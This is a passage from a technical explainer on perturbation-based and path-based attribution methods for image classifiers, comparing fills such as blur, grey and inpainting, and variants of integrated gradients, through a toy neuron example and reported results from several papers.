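| Fill value | Score with all pixels hidden | Drops for pixels 1, 2 and 3, each hidden alone | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, black | 0 | (2, 2, −1) | 3 |
| 1, middle grey | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
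| 1.33, the picture's own mean | 1.67 | (0.67, −0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| 2, white | 3 | (0, −2, 1) | −1 |

With a black fill, the drops add up to more than the score, because hiding either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone brings the score to zero, so each gets full credit. With the other fills the neuron stays active, so the drops add up to the difference between the two scores. Replacing every pixel with the mean still leaves a score of 1.67, so the drops account for only 0.33 of the score of 2. Pixel 2 also counts against the class with this fill because it is darker than the picture's average, even though brightness there supports the class.

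### Learning which region to hide

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the square with a mask that a computer optimises. The mask gives each pixel $u$ a number $m(u)$ between 0 (hidden) and 1 (unchanged). The masked picture is

$$\Phi(x; m)(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u),$$

where the fill $r$ is either an average colour or random noise. In a third version, the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel. The best mask solves

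$$\min_m\ \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m)).$$

The first term is the total amount hidden and the second is the score of class $c$, so the search is for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In the opposite preservation game, the search is for the smallest region that is enough on its own to keep the score high. In both games, the mask is the heatmap.

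This method is closely related to gradients. If the fill is zero, the slope of the score with respect to the mask, at the unchanged picture, is gradient times input. For the neuron, this gives (2, 2, −1), the same as the drops in score when the fill is black.

There can be more than one smallest mask. With a black fill, the neuron's score reaches zero if pixel 1 disappears, if pixel 2 disappears, or if both lose half their brightness. All three masks hide the same total amount, so the objective has the same value for each. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* reports a similar problem in real networks. It describes a search for pixels whose blurring raises the score of a chosen class, such as a moustache that counts against "abaya", a garment worn by women. With penalties only on the mask's size and roughness, each trial gave a different mask. The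 paper attributes this to softmax, because a class's probability can rise either when its own logit goes up or when the others go down. Adding a term that favours one of these routes made the masks consistent.

A more serious problem is that the search can find an adversarial pattern instead of the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network should have needed. Constant colours and noise caused this more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi use three countermeasures:

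- The mask has only 28 by 28 values, which the software enlarges and smooths to fit the picture.
- A penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring mask values.
- The picture shifts by a few random pixels during the search, so the mask can't depend on exact alignment.

The full objective is

$$\min_m\ \lambda_1\|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); m))\big],$$

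where $\tau$ is the random shift and $\beta$ is 3. The search takes 300 steps. The constraints have a cost, since the masks failed to pick out very small objects.

Masks have the advantage that anyone can check them by editing the picture. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi found more spoons than jars in some training images they looked at. In a photograph of a truck, another heatmap method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

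To test whether the masks depended on the fill, Fong and Vedaldi simplified masks learned with blur and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with constant, noise and blur fills. The probability fell quickly with all three, which makes it less likely that the masks worked only because of a peculiarity of blur. They also tested how often the highest point of the heatmap lay on an object of the right class, using about 20,000 pictures. It did so in 44.5 percent of cases with the grey square, 45.4 percent with a blurred disc and 37.5 percent with the optimised mask. They had not expected the mask to do well, because the smallest region that decides the classification may lie on another object, such as a spoon. These results are from 2017 and concern networks that have long been superseded, but later methods still use the same objective.

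### What blur leaves behind

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The usual Gaussian blur, with width $\sigma$, reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels to a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$ of its original value. With Fong and Vedaldi's $\sigma = 10$, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1 percent of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82 percent. The blur therefore removes the texture of fur and feathers but preserves colours and the overall layout. Doubling $\sigma$ to 20 still leaves the 100-pixel stripes with 45 percent of their contrast.

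A blurred picture can still contain evidence that a classifier can use. Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 correctly classified pictures with $\sigma = 10$, and the network still gave the right class an average probability of 0.32, compared with a chance level of 0.001 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A heatmap that compares these pictures with their blurred versions leaves out any evidence that survives the blurring.

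Fong and Vedaldi measured suppression on a scale from the original picture to the fully blurred one, so a suppression of 99 percent means that the probability has almost reached its value for the blurred picture. That value is not necessarily low.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that blurred reference images favour fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. The middle of a uniformly orange object may therefore get almost no relevance, even if the classifier recognises the object by its colour.

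Blurring can raise a score as well as lower it. If each pixel of (2, 1, 1) takes the average of itself and its direct neighbours, the picture becomes (1.5, 1.33, 1) and the neuron's score rises from 2 to 2.17. The score falls only with a wider blur, to 1.67 when all three pixels have the same value. In the experiments on undesirable pixels, blurring less than 4 percent of a picture raised the chosen class's probability considerably.

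### Grey, black and the edges they add

Many programs hide a region by setting its pixels to zero. Most networks receive pictures after a normalisation step that subtracts the average colour of the training data. Setting pixels to zero before this step makes them black, but setting them to zero afterwards gives them the average colour. For ImageNet, this is a slightly warm grey, (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) in red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1.

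Suppose the average pixel value in the neuron's training data is 1. With normalised values $z = x - 1$, the same neuron computes $z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3 + 1$. An input of three zeros then scores 1, because the constant term includes the effect of the average colour. A zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean "no evidence", whether it is a raw or a normalised value.

A reference image of one constant colour also gives no relevance to parts of the picture that already have that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a killer whale, whose black parts get no relevance when the reference image is black. Grey fur likewise gets none when the reference is grey.

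According to *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, several widely used methods fill hidden areas with different colours. RISE, which tests many random masks, uses black. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. LIME, which hides irregular segments of a picture, uses each segment's average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments and found that segment averages concealed less from the classifier than one colour for all segments, whichever colour was used. This weakness grew with the number of segments, which makes sense because many small patches in their own average colours look much like a blurred picture. Random colours for each segment did not have the problem.

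A patch of constant colour also adds edges that were not in the scene, and the classifier may respond to them as if they were part of it. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a freight car had an original probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car reduced this to 0.391, while greying out segments of the background and leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. Judged by these drops alone, the background would seem far more important than the car. Across 1,000 pictures, a 53-pixel grey square outside the object's box changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a realistic fill in the same place. At least some of the drop around an object is therefore a reaction to the square. RISE softens the edges by enlarging a coarse mask so that the transition is gradual.

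The outline of a masked region can reveal the class, since a grey patch in the shape of a bird still looks like a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes computing hidden pixels from their neighbours and adding some noise, to make them harder to spot. When half the pixels of small CIFAR-10 pictures were hidden, a network trained to detect the replacements made many more mistakes with this fill than with a fixed colour.

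Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence different fills leave behind. They cut out the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran the network Inception-v3 on the results.

| Fill | What it removes | What remains or appears | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | the whole picture | 92.3% |
| Blur | fine detail | colours and rough shape | 26.4% |
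| Grey | everything inside the outline | the outline, as a sharp edge | 13.3% |
| Generated background | the bird and its outline | the surroundings and any invented content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | everything inside the outline | the outline and an artificial texture | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen say that blurred and greyed birds are three times as recognisable as birds replaced with generated background. That is true for blur, but the factor for grey is only 1.5. Noise has the lowest rate even though the bird's shape is still visible, and this may be because noise disrupts the classifier, so a low rate doesn't prove that a fill is good. Conversely, some of the 8.9 percent may be correct guesses from the habitat, which the fill was supposed to leave alone.

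### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

A generated background comes from an inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, justify this approach with a different question. Instead of asking how the classifier reacts to a grey hole, they ask what it would predict on average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

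$$p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{hidden}} \sim p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}, x_{\text{hidden}})\big].$$

The FIDO method gives each pixel a probability of being hidden. It draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes with an inpainter, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. After 300 batches, which take about a minute per picture, the probabilities form the heatmap.

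In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) sort such fills into three categories. Baseline fills use fixed values such as grey. Marginal fills come from other images, regardless of the visible pixels. Conditional fills, which inpainters approximate, have to match the visible pixels. They prove that two classifiers with equal scores on all realistic images get equal heatmaps under exact conditional fills. With baseline or marginal fills, the heatmaps may differ, because the classifiers may score unrealistic images differently.

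Conditional fills are also less stable under small changes to the picture, because a small change in the visible pixels can lead to a quite different fill. Suppose a small change in the picture can change the score by at most $L$ times the size of the change. After hiding pixels, this factor is still $L$ with baseline or marginal fills, but rises to $L + 2BM$ with conditional fills, where $B$ is the largest possible score and $M$ describes how fast the plausible fills change with the visible pixels.

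The main weakness of inpainting is that it can restore the evidence the mask removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the mask covers a patch of snow, the inpainter fills the hole with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the score stays the same and the snow gets no credit. The inpainter may also paint snow over a masked dog, in which case the score stays high and the dog rightly gets no credit either. The heatmap is then almost empty, although the prediction depends entirely on the snow.

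The neuron shows the same effect if pixel 1 is always twice as bright as pixel 2 in the training data. An ideal inpainter restores either pixel exactly from the other, so hiding only one of them does not lower the neuron's output. Filling in either pixel with black lowered it by 2.

Chang and colleagues measured this ability to restore evidence, but counted it as a success. They hid random pixels in 1,000 pictures and checked how well each fill restored the probability of the right class. Two generative models did better than average colour, blur and random colours. Random holes should not remove an object, so a good fill should preserve the prediction. But restoring evidence is a drawback when the aim is to remove it.

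Researchers also disagree about whether to combine inpainting with deletion or preservation. Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because deletion gave more artefacts. In deletion, the search only has to raise the score of any one of the 999 other classes, which is how adversarial examples arise. Agarwal and Nguyen object that preservation makes the inpainter generate a whole background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do. In their tests on birds, the inpainter pasted feathers and beaks into the background.

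Comparisons of the resulting heatmaps do not clearly favour inpainting. One common measure is to draw a box around the highlighted pixels and count an error if it overlaps too little with a hand-drawn box around the object. In Chang and colleagues' own test on 50,000 pictures, FIDO's error rate was 57.0 percent with their strongest inpainter and 51.6 percent with blur. They argue that boxes are a poor standard for a method that highlights small decisive regions, and FIDO did score best on a measure that rewards small regions the classifier can still recognise. Agarwal and Nguyen measured 27.9 percent for the same method, but they used different pictures and drew the box differently, so the two papers' error rates are not comparable.

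Agarwal and Nguyen also measured the effect of inpainting separately from other changes. Growing the mask step by step, instead of optimising it all at once, reduced the error rate of Fong and Vedaldi's method from 29.35 to 24.4 percent. Replacing blur with inpainting reduced it only slightly further, to 24.03 percent. Inpainting helped LIME more, reducing its error rate from 28.05 to 26.55 percent. These tests used an inpainter from 2018, before diffusion models (which generate images by gradually removing noise) became standard.

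In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared five fills: average colour, pieces of a random training image, colours sampled from the same picture, a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole, and a diffusion model. They hid an increasing number of randomly chosen segments and averaged the remaining probability of the original class. The fill affected this average more than any other choice, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

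The basic difficulty remains even with better generators. Blücher and colleagues note that a diffusion model may paint an object of another class into the hole. Averaging over several fills would reduce this bias, but each extra fill takes more computation. In the tests in *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), fills that removed more information also pushed the picture further from the training data, and inpainting did not resolve this conflict. For medical microscope pictures of tissue, *IBO* (2024) uses inpainting because even fills that imitate a picture's colour statistics can leave visible artefacts.

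Two papers from 2025 control what replaces the removed region instead of accepting any likely content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion, a model that follows text prompts, to replace the highlighted patches with content from the classifier's second most probable class. It replaces between 10 and 50 percent of the picture, because Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object when the region is larger. A successful change shows which features separate these two classes, which is narrower than showing which features support the most probable class.

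*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses controlled fills to test a system that detects seals in photographs. Some edits replace the seals with ice or water, some replace them with boats, and others keep the seals but generate a new background. The researchers run the detector again on each edited picture, and experts judge whether the picture looks ecologically plausible. Changing only the background also gets around the husky problem, because someone who suspects that the snow matters can put the dog on grass and see whether the score falls. Sliding a square across the picture does not require such a suspicion beforehand.

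### Masking until the score reaches zero

None of the fills guarantees a score of zero, but one can search for a root point by masking more:

1. Choose a quantity whose zero has a meaning, such as the difference between the logits of the class and its strongest rival, or the log-odds, $\log p - \log(1-p)$, which Chang and colleagues use. A softmax probability needs a threshold instead, such as chance level.
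2. Choose a fill and hide a small region or apply a narrow blur.
3. Run the classifier. If the score is still above zero, widen the blur or enlarge the mask.
4. Once the score has fallen below zero, bisect between the last two settings to locate the root.
5. If the score is still positive after the whole picture has changed, use the lowest-scoring version as the reference and report its score. The heatmap explains only the difference.

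The last step matters for the neuron. If hidden pixels are filled with the picture's mean of 1.33, hiding pixel 1 lowers the score from 2 to 1.33, and hiding pixel 3 as well lowers it to 1. Hiding pixel 2 too raises the score to 1.67. The best available reference is therefore (1.33, 1, 1.33), which gives the heatmap (0.67, 0, 0.33) and leaves a score of 1.

A darker fill does bring the score to zero. When all three pixels have the same value $c$, the score is $s = 2c - 1$, so a uniform picture with $c = 0.5$ is a root. The heatmap for this root is (1.5, 1, −0.5), and its entries sum to the full score of 2. However, the colour is now chosen because it produces a zero, and a different classifier would need a different shade.

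Agarwal and Nguyen's step-by-step mask follows a similar procedure. It starts with nothing hidden and hides the two mask cells with the steepest gradients at each step, until the probability reaches chance level, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365, a scene dataset with 365 classes. They took the rule for choosing cells from a method for constructing adversarial examples. The coarse 28 by 28 mask and the blur limit what such a search can exploit, but a low score alone can't show that the object is gone. Applying the finished mask with a different fill, as Fong and Vedaldi did, is a useful check. If the score collapses with blur but not with grey or a generated background, the blur probably contributed more to the drop than hiding the region did.

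## Summing gradients along a path from the reference image

A black or fully blurred reference image is easy to inspect, but it is usually far from the picture, which makes a one-step Taylor expansion unreliable. The neuron in the running example has the score $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1)$, which is 2 for the picture (2, 1, 1). An expansion at the black image accounts for none of this score, while the slopes at the picture give relevances that add up to 3. Neither set of slopes holds over the whole distance, because the neuron becomes active partway between the two images.

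Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the single slope with an average over the straight line from the reference image $x'$ to the picture $x$:

$$R_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The input is the reference image at $\alpha = 0$ and the picture at $\alpha = 1$. If the reference is black, the images in between are darker copies of the picture.

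The neuron's input to the ReLU is $3\alpha - 1$ along this line. The gradient is therefore zero for the first third of the line and (1, 2, −1) for the rest, so its average is (0.67, 1.33, −0.67). Multiplying this average by (2, 1, 1) element by element gives the heatmap (1.33, 1.33, −0.67), which adds up to 2.

Searching the same line for a root by bisection gave the same heatmap. The root is at $\alpha = 1/3$, so the Taylor decomposition multiplies the full gradient there by the remaining two thirds of the distance, while integrated gradients multiplies two thirds of the gradient by the full distance. The two methods agree whenever the score stays at zero up to the root and is linear after it. In a deep network the line usually crosses many linear regions. Integrated gradients then sums an exact one-step expansion within each region, while a Taylor decomposition applies the slopes of one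 region to the whole distance from the root to the image.

### Why the relevances add up

The relevances add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ for any reference image, a property called completeness. To prove it, write the score along the line as $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,(x_p - x'_p).$$

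Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ and the right side into $\sum_p R_p$. The equality still holds if the line crosses ReLU hinges at isolated points, because the score is continuous and each piece can be integrated separately. If the reference image has a score of zero, completeness is the same as conservation. Unlike a root point for a Taylor decomposition, the reference does not have to border the picture's linear region.

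The result also depends only on the scores, not on how the network computes them. In the earlier example with $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$, the score equals $x_2$, but the z⁺-rule gave half of it to pixel 1. Integrated gradients from black gives (0, 1), because the slope for pixel 1 is zero along the whole line.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$R_p \approx (x_p - x'_p)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

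For the neuron, two points give relevances that add up to 3, ten points give 2.1 and a hundred give 2.01. Completeness requires the sum to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so a large gap between the two shows that more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5 percent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. This check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in different pixels that cancel out.

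### Saturation

A score saturates when it stops rising although the evidence for it keeps growing. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives the input no relevance. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the input's change of 2, which gives 1, the full change in score.

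Photograph classifiers behave similarly. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Inception V4's output for the correct class rose quickly near the black end of the path and then levelled off. Most of the score difference therefore comes from very dark copies of the picture, which are unlike ordinary training photographs. Integrated gradients solves the problem of the flat score at the picture, but it relies on how the network behaves on these dark copies.

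### The same reference, other paths

The completeness proof works for any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the reference to the picture. The general formula is

$$R_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_p'(\alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

and different paths can give different heatmaps. The table starts from black each time and changes the neuron's pixels either together or one after another.

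| Path from black | Where the score leaves zero | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels together | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |
| Pixel 1, then 2, then 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, −1) |
| Pixel 2, then 1, then 3 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (2, 1, −1) |
| Pixel 3, then 1, then 2 | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Pixel 3, then 2, then 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |

Each heatmap equals the Taylor decomposition at the point where the path crosses the hinge, so choosing a path for this neuron means choosing a root. The heatmaps in the last two rows match those from blacking out pixel 2 and pixel 1.

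Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and prove that no other single path always gives equal relevance to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Shapley values also treat such inputs equally, because they average over every order in which the pixels can be changed. For the neuron, the average over all six orders happens to match the straight-line heatmap. But for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, the straight line gives the whole score to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the line, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

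### Pixels that match the reference

The factor $x_p - x'_p$ comes from the chain rule and is the rate at which pixel $p$ changes along the straight path. A pixel with the same value in the input and the reference image doesn't change along this path, so its relevance is zero however strongly the classifier depends on it.

The picture (2, 0.5, 0) also has a score of 2. Pixel 3 is black, which helps the class because brightness there lowers the score. With a black reference, the heatmap is (1.33, 0.67, 0), so pixel 3 gets no relevance. With a white reference, which scores 3, the heatmap is (0, −3, 2). Pixel 3 then has the highest relevance, but pixel 1 gets none because it is white.

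The killer whale mentioned earlier is a photographic example of the same problem, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a black camera. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that pixels at the reference value get no relevance because they count as missing. The article's medical example shows why that can be wrong. If the reference value for blood sugar is 0, a patient's actual blood sugar of 0 gets no relevance, although that level would be fatal.

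The choice of reference matters for skin lesions because they are often darker than the skin around them. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) note that a black reference gives a dark lesion almost no relevance, and use random noise instead. *Deep Transfer Learning for Automated Diagnosis of Skin Lesions from Photographs* (2020) used a black reference and found relevance mainly at the edges of lesions. The paper calls this plausible because melanomas often have uneven edges. But a black reference reduces the relevance of a dark interior anyway, so the heatmaps are weak evidence that the edges mattered more to the network.

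The reference image could set each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further from its current value, so that every pixel differs from the original. However, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* objects that such an image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing evidence.

### Averaging over training images

With several references, a pixel is unlikely to match all of them. For the picture (2, 0.5, 0), averaging the heatmaps from the black and white references gives (0.67, −1.17, 1), so every pixel now has nonzero relevance. These values sum to 0.5, which is the picture's score of 2 minus the references' average score of 1.5.

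Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the references from the training data. Their method, expected gradients, averages over both the reference and the position on the line:

$$R_p = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_p - x'_p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

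Here $D$ is the distribution of training images, and $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each draw takes one training image and one $\alpha$, computes the gradient at the resulting blend and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. The heatmap is the average over many draws. This avoids computing a full path for every reference, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that the sum converges more slowly than with a single reference.

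Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test assumes the measures are independent, even though all of them use the same kind of data. Many of the margins were also small, such as 3.731 against 3.667.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on handwritten digits that were altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the class. The network reached more than 99 percent accuracy. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it. An edge detector's heatmap of the digit looked more natural but had little to do with how the network worked.

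With averaging, the heatmap explains why this picture scores differently from the average training image, so a feature that most training images share may get little relevance. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope slides, warns that references sampled from the data are also less useful when they belong to the same class as the input. It samples references from the opposite class instead, for example patches from tumour-free slides to explain a slide with a tumour. The images along the path are also unrealistic blends of two photographs, as in the bisection search.

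### Blurring as the path

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred picture and gradually sharpen it. Let $L(t)$ be the picture after a Gaussian blur of strength $t$. Their method, BlurIG, uses the path formula with $L(t)$ in place of the straight line:

$$R_p = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f}{\partial L_p}\big(L(t)\big)\,\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial t}\, dt.$$

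Xu and colleagues chose this path because a perturbation should only destroy information. If it adds a shape, the score may change because the network detects something that is not in the original picture. Gaussian blur creates no such structure because it never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. It is the only smoothing filter with this property that also treats all directions and scales alike. Scaling the picture down to black creates no new spots either, but it can make dark ones darker. A path from random noise can add new spots, and they attribute spurious highlights in a starfish photograph to this.

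The path also shows which level of detail a network relies on. Most of the relevance accumulated between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels for a steel arch bridge, and between 3 and 0 for a Maltese dog. The dog probably required finer detail because dog breeds are hard to tell apart without it.

Xu and colleagues tested the heatmaps by measuring how well relevance separated pixels inside a hand-drawn box from those outside, where 1 is perfect separation. On 9,684 ImageNet pictures, BlurIG scored 0.738, while integrated gradients scored 0.710 from a black reference image and 0.729 when averaged over a black and a white one. The gap was smaller on 141 retina images, where BlurIG scored 0.831 and integrated gradients from black scored 0.828.

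BlurIG's path starts from a picture blurred so heavily that Xu and colleagues assume it contains no information, though they say the method needs no reference image. That assumption fails for the neuron in the running example, because fully blurring (2, 1, 1) gives every pixel the picture's mean, which still scores 1.67. The neuron stays active throughout the sharpening, so its gradient never changes. The heatmap is therefore the same as the one from filling with the mean, (0.67, −0.67, 0.33), and leaves most of the score unexplained. A straight line from the same blurred image also gives this heatmap.

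Blurring also brings its own bias. In photographs of a baboon, BlurIG emphasised the overall shape, especially the head and limbs. Integrated gradients emphasised light areas when the path started from a black image, and the animal's pink face and bottom when it started from a greyscale copy.

### Letting the network choose the path

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often have scattered relevance on background pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this noise to the path. In one of the paper's examples, the score hardly changed after the first 30 percent of the line, but the gradient remained large. Most of that gradient pointed away from the path, so its effects on the total score cancelled across pixels, but individual irrelevant pixels still accumulated positive or negative relevance. Checking completeness does not reveal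 this problem, because the relevances still add up to the correct total.

Their method chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start at the reference image and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, select the 10 percent with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move these pixels towards their values in the picture, and add slope times movement to their relevance.
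4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel matches the picture.

The method delays changing pixels with steep slopes, in case their slopes become smaller later. It therefore assumes that a steep slope along the path is more likely to be noise than evidence. It also takes longer for a single image, because each step depends on the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel.

An unrestricted path may move far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, evenly spaced points on the line that the path must visit. On ImageNet pictures with the Inception network, the guided path without anchors raised the separation score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina images it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but adding 20 anchors raised it to 0.863. On ImageNet the anchors lowered the score to 0.696, so the best path depends on the type of image.

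A guided path gives the neuron in the running example the same heatmap as before. The neuron's slopes are all zero until the hinge, so all pixels start changing together. Beyond the hinge the slopes are constant, so the order in which pixels change makes no difference. A guided path also assigns nothing to the pixels of a black whale when the reference image is black, because they already have their final values and never change.

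### Many nearby points instead of a path

SmoothTaylor, described earlier, avoids distant references by averaging over copies of the image with random noise added. The user chooses the amount of noise instead of a reference image.

Goh and colleagues tested this by replacing the most relevant regions with random values and measuring how much of the score remained, so lower numbers are better. On the network DenseNet121, integrated gradients scored 23.63 with a black reference image and 21.43 when averaged over 20 noise images. SmoothTaylor scored 21.13 with a noise level of 0.3 or 0.5, in units of the normalised pixel values. It scored 23.45 with a noise level of 0.0001, hardly better than the black reference, because most copies stayed in the picture's linear region and shared its gradient. It scored 23.54 with a noise level of 2 because the copies were too far from the picture.

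The size of the linear region varies between pictures, so Goh and colleagues also searched for the best noise level for each picture. This lowered the score to 19.55, but part of the improvement comes from the selection itself, because the search minimised the same score they reported.

### Adding structure before detail

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep the black reference but change the order in which the picture appears. They treat the difference between picture and reference as a matrix, separately for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row:

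$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0.$$

The strongest patterns usually contain the large structures of a photograph, and the weak ones its fine detail and noise. The path fades in pattern $i$ between $\alpha = s_i$ and $\alpha = s_i + \omega$, where

$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong appears between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest appears between about 0.6 and 1. At $\omega = 1$, all patterns appear together, and the method is the same as ordinary integrated gradients. At each of 200 steps, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in the image and adds the product to the heatmap.

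Kim and colleagues evaluated the heatmaps by restoring pixels in order of relevance, removing them in the same order, and subtracting the average score during removal from the average score during restoration. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the spectral path scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for the straight line and 0.312 for BlurIG. It also scored highest on the other two ImageNet networks, but BlurIG scored highest on pet photographs with ResNet-18, and another method scored highest on flowers. The decomposition increased the average time per heatmap only slightly, from 1.05 to 1.21 seconds.

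The ordering has a mathematical justification, because the strongest patterns reconstruct the image more closely than any other set of the same size. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the heatmap is faithful to the classifier, and they also list the fixed reference as a limitation. A black pixel can now get some relevance, since the first few patterns may brighten it before later ones darken it again. But if its slope stays the same throughout, the two changes cancel and its relevance is still zero.

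### A path through the predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference image by what the classifier predicts. It treats a prediction as "no evidence" when all $C$ classes have the same probability, $1/C$. The method starts with the input image and changes it until the prediction approaches these equal probabilities.

It first sets the intermediate predictions. The square roots of a set of class probabilities form a vector of length one, so every prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. The path follows the shortest arc between the picture's prediction and the uniform one, called the Fisher–Rao geodesic after a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If the neuron's sum is the logit of class A and the only other class has a logit of 0, the probability of A starts at 0.88, falls to 0.71 halfway along the arc, and ends at 0.5.

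The method then looks for images that produce these predictions:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next planned one.
2. Find a direction $v$ by solving $(G + \lambda I + \gamma_1 L^\top L)\,v = g + \gamma_2 L^\top L\,x$, where $x$ is now the current image. $G$ measures how strongly pixel changes affect the prediction, $\lambda$ penalises large changes, and the terms with $L$ penalise rough ones.
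3. Move against $v$, with limits on the change in both the prediction and the pixels.
4. Multiply each pixel's change by its average slope over the step, using the logit of the explained class.
5. After the last step, add up the products and reverse their sign, since the path ran away from the picture.

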